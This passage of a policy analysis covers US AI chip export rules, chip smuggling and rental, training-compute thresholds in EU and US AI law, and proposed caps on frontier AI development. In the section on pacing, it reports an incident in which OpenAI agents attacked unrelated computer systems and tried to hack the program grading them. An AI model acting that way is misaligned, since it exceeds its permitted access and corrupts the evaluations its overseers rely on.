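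The basic quota for each country was 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Companies that met strict security conditions could get much more. Because the quota counted TPP rather than chips, nobody could get more computing power out of it by choosing different chip models.

Each buyer could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the country's quota. Analysts expected smugglers to split large orders among shell companies. Thirty companies could have bought 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the country's basic quota for three years. In April 2025 Reuters reported that officials were considering lowering the limit to about 500 chips. A smuggler would then have needed more than three times as many companies to buy the same number of chips, but registering a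 company is cheap compared with the value of 500 chips.

Nobody can test these predictions, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May of that year, according to *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. BIS formally removed the rule from the regulations only in November 2026.

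### What applies in December 2026

Two BIS rules, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) and *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), set out most of the current policy.

| Transaction | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Sale to China of chips more powerful than the H200 class | BIS normally refuses a licence |
| Sale from the US to China of H200-class or weaker chips | BIS decides case by case, with a volume limit |
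| Sale of restricted chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | BIS normally refuses a licence |
| Sale of restricted chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Licence needed, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US |
| Sale of restricted chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies a lot of computing power | Licence needed, decided case by case |

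The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but faster memory. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump decided to allow its sale to approved Chinese customers. The January rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the 2023 threshold of 4,800. It also limits memory speed, which had made the H20 useful, to below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

The rule also makes it harder to design a new chip just under the limits. Only models already on sale in the United States on 15 January 2026 qualify, and the exporter must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. BIS appears to have set the limits to fit existing products such as AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example and which has a TPP of about 20,900.

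The United States now also limits volume. A company's total shipments of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of its total shipments of that model to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had sold one million H200s to American customers, it could sell 500,000 to China. The allowance stops growing once American customers move to newer chips.

The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The H200 policy combines a limit on quantity with a 25 per cent tariff. It covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States first, and the tariff applies when they do.

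So far Beijing has restricted this trade more than the American volume limit has. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, each with an allowance of up to 100,000 chips. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

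Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an illustrative $25,000 each, that is 96,000 chips, which is consistent with deliveries of about 10,000 to each approved buyer. The chips in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion at the same price, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the figure of 600,000 is too high. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these products to China, but did not give a reason.

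### Smuggled chips

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000. If all of those were H100s, they had as much processing performance as about 935,000 H20s, while 10,000 H100s would match only about 67,000 H20s. The range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor source of China's computing power in 2024 or one of the main ones.

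Criminal cases give firmer evidence of how smugglers work. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes prosecutions filed between November 2025 and October 2026. The defendants allegedly used a front company to buy the chips legally in the United States, named a false recipient on the paperwork and had a broker in Southeast Asia redirect the shipment. Prosecutors charged eleven people, and two had pleaded guilty by the end of November 2026.

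Janford Realtor, a front company in Tampa, was supposedly a real estate agency. In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors said the scheme exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s, and that workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In October 2026, officers arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on charges of smuggling servers worth over $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

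A still larger case concerns Super Micro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. According to Choudhury's *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (2026), prosecutors charged three people at the company in March 2026 over servers worth about $2.5 billion. The three allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers.

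These are mostly allegations, and some of the shipments never arrived, but they give a rough check on the estimate for 2024. Assuming, for illustration, a price of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the four smaller cases and the Super Micro case would involve about 87,000 chips. Spread over three years, that is still well above 10,000 a year, and it excludes smuggling that the authorities did not catch. If the charges are broadly right, the low end of Grunewald and Fist's range looks too low.

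The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis has a much higher figure. It found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, that is 750,000 to one million chips. This total covers several years, so it could be compatible with the upper part of the range for 2024, but it depends on one firm's data.

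### Rented chips

A company can use a chip without owning it. A data centre in Malaysia can buy H100s and let a developer in Shanghai train a model on them over the internet. Before November 2026 the controls mainly concerned where a chip was and who owned it, so Chinese companies could remotely use hardware that they could not import.

Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad may have been another gap in the limits. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that these subsidiaries needed licences for advanced chips wherever they were. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that some may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences before then, while Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap.

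The January rule supports the officials, because it "maintains" the policy of refusing such licences. But the government had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule a year earlier without formally replacing it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this left companies unsure which earlier requirements still applied.

The November rule is the first to deal directly with rented chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that restricted chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. The rule also covers Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit equals about 760 H200s or 2,400 A100s. At full speed, 2,400 A100s would take about four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

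An operator might try to stay below the limit by dividing a customer's work among several data centres. The rule therefore counts data centres together if they share resources and work as one system. This should catch most attempts to split a large training run, because the sites have to exchange data. It is a weaker check on inference, since separate sites can answer different users' questions without being linked. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them on chips abroad.

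Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show people, are exempt. The same chips can train language models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, develops both kinds of system. To enforce the exemption, a data centre has to know who its customer is and what the customer is computing.

Ownership is hard to check too. *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. The new licence requirement for five countries exempts companies with American headquarters if exporters report the sales. A company owned by Chinese individuals rather than a Chinese parent company might qualify. Smugglers could also move to a country that isn't on the list,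 though the Commerce Secretary can add more.

Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop. Those that ignore the deadline "face future export restrictions", so the threat matters most to companies that want to keep buying American chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that by 5 December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of those deals may still go ahead under licence.

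The legality of earlier rentals is now in dispute. Morrison Foerster says the November rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about data centres that had served Chinese companies. If BIS is right, some rentals that the industry regarded as legal avoidance were illegal evasion.

### How much computing power China lost

A rule can work even if some people get around it, as Delhi's driving ban did. Smuggling, rentals and DeepSeek's success with the H800 therefore don't prove that the export controls failed, though many people have concluded that they did. It is more useful to compare China's computing power with what it would have had if Nvidia could have sold it any chip.

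Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that they would have had much more computing power without the export limits. They would not pay smugglers or rent chips thousands of kilometres away if they could easily buy the same hardware at home. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. DeepSeek's results are weak evidence against the later controls, since V3 used chips that became restricted only in October 2023.

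The global distribution of computing power suggests the same conclusion. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15 per cent. But American companies were also spending far more on AI, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide their machines. There is no similar country without controls to compare China with, so nobody can say how much of the gap the controls caused.

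When Washington relaxed its limit on the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies wanted more computing power. James reports that domestic chips had by then taken over much of the Chinese market. The American controls probably helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor, but Beijing's import restrictions did the same. A shortage of Nvidia chips in China from 2026 onwards therefore does not by itself show what American policy achieved.

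The evidence suggests that the controls made advanced computing scarcer and more expensive in China, especially after October 2023, but did not stop determined buyers from getting it.

### Location checks

Export officials usually learn a chip's intended destination but not its current location. Several proposals would require chips to have a way to verify their location. The most promising method, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is to send signals to each chip and time the replies.

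Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. A secret digital key in the chip would stop another device from answering in its place, unless someone copied the key.

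A late reply doesn't prove smuggling, since a slow network can also cause a delay, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply at all. CSET therefore recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It concludes that the system would cost a "feasible but non-trivial" amount and would help enforcement by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs. But it warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings. Location checks also don't prevent remote access, because a chip in Malaysia passes no matter who is renting it.

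The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to use some method of checking where chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track chips. Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

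Others worry that the bill is too weak. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company could prepare for inspections if it knew when they were coming. The Super Micro allegations make that a reasonable concern, since even an inspector on site may not recognise fake servers. Rehman also objects that the department has up to a year to impose the first requirements.

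Pressure for such checks grew in November, when Senator Pete Ricketts said that Nvidia still had to answer for "unaccounted-for chips", according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). A ban passed by Congress would be harder to reverse than BIS's existing policy of refusing most such sales, which BIS can change without consulting the public, as it did for the H200.

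## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Nvidia designed chips to fall just under the limits in American export rules, and AI developers could respond to compute thresholds in the same way. A developer that wants to avoid the legal duties that apply above a threshold can keep its training compute below the threshold, or look for computation that the law doesn't count.

### The laws and their duties

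| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Tell the government about training runs, security measures and safety-test results |
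| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Took effect in January 2026 | Publish a report when releasing a model and report safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours |

California sets a revenue threshold as well as a compute threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Affiliated companies' revenue counts toward that threshold, so a large developer can't escape this duty by training its models through a small subsidiary.

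The European threshold, unlike the American ones, only creates a presumption that a model is among the most capable and so poses a "systemic risk". A provider above 10²⁵ FLOP can present evidence that its model is not that advanced, but it can't rely on safety measures it has taken or plans to take. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under a driving ban, by contrast, a car with the right plate may run however much it pollutes. The possibility of designation makes it less attractive to stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but only if the Commission notices the model and acts.

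Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that they will. Because developers plan large runs in advance, the notice can be due before training ends. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it gained this power only on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Enforcement has therefore had little time to affect training plans.

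The EU threshold may change. Article 51 of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to amend it in light of technical developments. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force in September.

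### Counting a model's FLOP

For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

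6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The main training run uses about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 63 per cent of the European threshold of 10²⁵. Fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model on chosen examples, might add 15 per cent to that figure and bring the total to 7.2 × 10²⁴, still under the threshold. The developer could use almost 24 trillion tokens in the main run before reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, and would need about 238 trillion to reach 10²⁶.

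The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, found by multiplying the number of chips, their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At half their peak speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 23 days and 10²⁶ in just under eight months.

Estimates are allowed to be wrong by up to 30 per cent. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and be over the threshold without knowing it. The model in the example would stay below the threshold even with the largest permitted error.

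Unlike the American chip rules, the Commission's method counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic may finish training sooner, but the FLOP count stays the same.

### Ways to lower the count

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to make a model more capable without a matching rise in the training compute that a law counts: fine-tuning, reusing an earlier model, expanding one, and using more compute for each answer. It was written before the Commission published its counting rules. Most of its estimates come from experiments with models much smaller and older than those of 2026, so they are only a rough guide to what developers can do now.

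Fine-tuning normally takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training, so it hardly matters whether a law counts it. But a developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then use another 2 × 10²⁵ to train it on the same kind of general text and call that fine-tuning. If the law counts only the first run, the model stays under 10²⁶ although it took 1.1 × 10²⁶ to make. Executive Order 14110 didn't say whether fine-tuning counted. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted it only for models already above 10²⁶. SB 53 closes this loophole by including later fine-tuning and other major changes in the total.

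Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute. They start from a scaling law, an observed relationship between a model's compute and its error in predicting text. In the version they use, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. To cut the error by 2 per cent, the smallest improvement they could confidently distinguish from chance, a developer has to multiply compute by

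0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

or add 14.4 per cent. This rule would spare the many small developers who adapt existing models. (The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone.) However, it would create another line to stop short of. A developer at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could add 14 per cent without counting it and end at 1.03 × 10²⁶. Small amounts of fine-tuning can occasionally matter too. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one method that greatly improved a language model's performance with 1 per cent of the original compute or less.

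Reusing an existing model can save more compute. In distillation, a new "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Two related techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation, use agents that have already learned a task to train new ones faster. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these methods can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to about tenfold.

A tenfold reduction in compute is probably too high an estimate for language models. Some of the evidence compares only the sizes of student and teacher models. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than the BERT model it was distilled from, but a smaller student isn't necessarily as good as its teacher. Where Pistillo and Villalobos compare language models with equal performance, the best distilled ones needed 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. The tenfold reductions from kickstarting and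 reincarnation come from agents that learn by trial and error, not from language models.

A developer could also train a strong teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student model that falls below. Suppose the teacher has 300 billion parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A student with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the European threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the scheme's success depends on whether regulators check for unreleased models.

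Model expansion starts a large model from the parameters of a smaller trained one, then continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving in training compute at 20 to 76 per cent. The highest figure comes from an image model, and the study behind it also found savings of 39 and 60 per cent for two early language models. A 76 per cent saving would reduce a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold. A 20 per cent saving would leave it at 3.2 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold.

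To correct for these savings, Pistillo and Villalobos propose lower thresholds for models that use such techniques, for example 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU for a distilled model. A fixed discount of this size would be unfair to a developer whose method saved only 60 per cent. They also propose a simpler rule that gives the distilled model, or student, the same duties as its teacher whenever the teacher is above the threshold. New York's legislature took a similar approach in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which was later amended. That version covered models distilled from a frontier model if their computing costs exceeded $5 million.

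### What the European Commission counts

The Commission's 2025 guidelines settle many of these questions for the EU. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission says it will enforce the Act on this basis. (Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year later. This may be a slip or a revised version, and the details here come from the 2025 text.)

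Providers must generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before release. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the main training run as work on the same model, so dividing the work into stages doesn't lower the count. US immigration officials made a similar change when they began to select workers rather than registrations in the visa lottery.

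Heim and Koessler had argued for counting only the main run. They pointed out that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent as much compute, that developers repeat it many times, and that scaling laws describe only the main run. But they estimated that improvements after the main run can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. The Commission's broader count has looked more sensible since 2024, when OpenAI showed with its o1 model that a model's reasoning improves as the developer spends more compute on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that follows the main run.

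Developers must also count the compute used to train any existing parameters they merge or build on. This prevents them from presenting an expanded model as two small runs, but expanding a model still takes less compute than training one of the same size from scratch.

The rules are stricter still for synthetic data, which AI models generate. If a developer trains on synthetic data that is not public, it has to count the compute used to generate that data, including any data it discarded. If it generated 100 samples and trained on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100.

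Distillation remains the largest gap, because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose the 300-billion-parameter teacher generates 2 trillion of the student's 15 trillion tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the student's total to 3.9 × 10²⁴, still well below the threshold. If the teacher generates ten versions of everything and the developer keeps only the best, generation alone takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the student over the threshold. The rule therefore catches developers who generate far more data than they use, but not those who use most of what they generate.

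A developer can also avoid counting synthetic data by making it public, because the Commission excludes public data. Competitors could then train on the data too, so few developers are likely to publish it just to lower their count.

The Act may still cover a teacher that a company never releases. Under the guidelines, a model is on the EU market if the company uses it internally for something essential to a product or service it provides to others. Using the teacher to produce a commercial student could meet that test. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover models they keep in-house. If the Act covers the teacher, the developer has to assess and reduce its risks. The student's own compute count would still be low, so the Commission would probably have to designate it to impose the same duties.

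A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model with 70 billion parameters, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company can't determine or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies which modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

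Read literally, the one-third rule would let two companies avoid the threshold by splitting a large training run. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an independent company adds 2.9 × 10²⁴, slightly less than a third. The finished model took 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the first company stayed below the threshold and the second does not count as a provider. The arrangement fails if the second company acts on the first one's behalf, because all the compute then belongs to the first company's model. The Commission calls the one-third figure "indicative", so it could still hold the second company responsible if its changes made the model significantly more capable or dangerous.

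| Route | Estimate by Pistillo and Villalobos | Treatment in the 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15% more compute is enough for a clear gain in general ability | Counts if the original provider does it; another company can add up to a third without becoming a provider |
| Model reuse | Up to about 10 times less compute | Generating private training data counts; training the teacher does not |
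| Model expansion | 20–76% less compute | Earlier training counts, but the saving remains |
| Extra inference | 100 to 1,000 times more inference saves about 100 times in training | Counts when it produces private training data, not when customers use the model |

### More compute for each answer

Extra inference is the hardest route to close because it takes place after training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can replace about 99 per cent of a model's training compute. The gains usually level off after that, but they continue for longer in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers. In those fields, 100,000 to a million times more inference can make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold cut in training compute.

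*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) uses a similar exchange rate, in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. Running a model at 10,000 times the usual inference compute is then equivalent to raising its training compute by 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 powers of ten. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, would perform like one trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP when run this way.

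The cost of inference limits this kind of avoidance. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the compute costs $100. A company with millions of users can't offer that for every question, but somebody who needs one dangerous answer might pay it. The developer must also know how to use the extra compute effectively. Ord notes that many methods eventually stop improving, but that companies were quickly finding better ones. OpenAI, for example, had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much inference compute as its smallest reasoning model. Ord thought that OpenAI's deep research tool, based on o3, might already outperform a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while technically remaining below that threshold.

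Pistillo and Villalobos suggest converting extra inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. Ord points out that the same model could then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The law would have to regulate how people use a model as well as the model itself. Ord considers a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models specially trained to benefit from long reasoning. That rule would still apply to the model rather than its use, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of training qualify.

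Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add controls on inference. Ansari assessed 20 possible ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and judged that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. For instance, cloud companies could check the identity of large customers. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, and many become less effective when people run open models on their own computers. These ratings involve a good deal of judgement. A second person who rated seven of the methods agreed exactly with Ansari on five.

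### Hidden compute and saved compute

Most of these techniques have ordinary uses. Even without any law, developers would distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and would build on old models to save time and money. The important distinction for a counting rule is between leaving compute out of the count and actually using less.

A developer that relabels a long training run as fine-tuning, or divides it between two companies, still uses the same amount of compute. This is avoidance if the law permits it, and evasion if the developer misreports the total. Better counting rules can stop it, and the Commission's guidelines already include many of them. Secretly training a teacher model is similar, because the student model benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own total.

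A developer that finds a better algorithm, or expands an old model instead of starting again, uses less compute for the same result. No counting rule can capture this saving, because the developer has already counted all the compute it used. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three every year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. To keep covering models of that ability, a law would have to lower its threshold or test for the ability directly.

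### Models just below a threshold

If developers were training smaller models to avoid these laws, the models might cluster just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, as Nvidia's chips for China did below the American limits. The available counts do not show whether this is happening. On 30 December 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and none above 10²⁶ in the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. To detect clustering, a researcher would need to count the models just below each threshold and check whether there were more than the counts slightly further away would suggest.

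The absence of models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 is weak evidence that developers were avoiding the threshold, because the cost of such a run, which Pistillo and Villalobos put at around $100 million, is enough to explain it. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 Claude models doesn't settle the question either, because it did not say how far below 10²⁶ FLOP most of them were.

Outsiders would struggle to detect bunching, because many developers don't publish their training compute. If an outside estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could appear anywhere between 4.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.8 × 10²⁵. A tight cluster of models just below the threshold would then look like an ordinary spread. Notices to the Commission don't solve this problem, because developers below the threshold don't have to send them. The AI Office could detect bunching more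 easily by requesting technical documentation from providers of smaller models.

AI developers also have less reason to stay just under the threshold than Nvidia had with its chips. A chip slightly over the American limit needed a licence that Nvidia might not get, whereas a model slightly over 10²⁵ FLOP means extra work for its developer. A company that already has staff to test and report on one such model can cover a second with relatively little effort. The incentive to stay under is stronger for a smaller company whose first large model falls close to the threshold.

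### A first filter

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued, in Ansari's summary, that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. She also warned that thresholds ignore many techniques that improve a model after training. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, says that a threshold encourages developers to get their models below it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

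Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a poor measure of risk, but they think Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They see a threshold as a first filter that identifies models for regulators to examine and requires companies to study those models' risks. More careful tests should then determine which safety measures a model needs. Compute suits the first step because developers can estimate it before training begins, and cloud companies can check it without learning trade secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so small developers usually stay exempt. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with such tests, or with the number of users.

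This answer is convincing for harmless models above a threshold, since later tests can clear them, but less so for dangerous models below it, which regulators may never test. If Anthropic's figures count the same compute as California's SB 53 does, the law's requirement that developers publish a report on each new frontier model did not apply to the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

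The lower European threshold should cover more of these models, but it also covers many others. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. Some will be much less capable than the best models, but their providers will still have to notify the Commission and either argue for an exemption or meet the full set of duties.

Changing the threshold can reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other. Heim and Koessler argue that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it because more small companies can afford to exceed it. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold without including every other model of that size, but it first has to find out what the model can do.

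## Proposed caps on frontier AI development

The compute thresholds in European and American law let developers train models of any size if they accept extra duties. During 2026, researchers and AI companies proposed limits on development itself, and they have argued openly about how companies might game each one. Nobody has tried any of these limits, so all estimates of their effects are forecasts.

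### The calls to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

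Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, not to stop training models. His plan has three steps: leading companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

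In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice and warns that policymakers will choose a flawed mechanism unless someone works out a better one first. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead may benefit from a rule that slows everyone equally.

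### A ceiling on each training run

The simplest cap would forbid any training run above a fixed number of FLOP. A country that adopted it alone would hold back only its own companies, so supporters want an international agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has proposed one called Plan S.

To enforce a treaty cap, inspectors would have to find large groups of chips, and a lower cap would require them to find smaller groups too. At half their peak speed, 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about 64 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but less than eight months to reach 10²⁴. Countries would therefore need to track only very large data centres under a cap of 10²⁶, but a cap of 10²⁴ would also require them to track clusters that fit in one room, perhaps with the help of location checks on chips.

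Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed cap, just as they weaken a legal threshold. A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would not have stopped most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would have to find ever smaller clusters. They could also limit the research that produces better algorithms.

### A ceiling on research

Several proposals would limit how much computing power a company uses to improve AI, whatever the size of any single training run. These limits would also cover the experiments researchers run to find better algorithms. Lifland and colleagues suggested that US law could require companies to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else.

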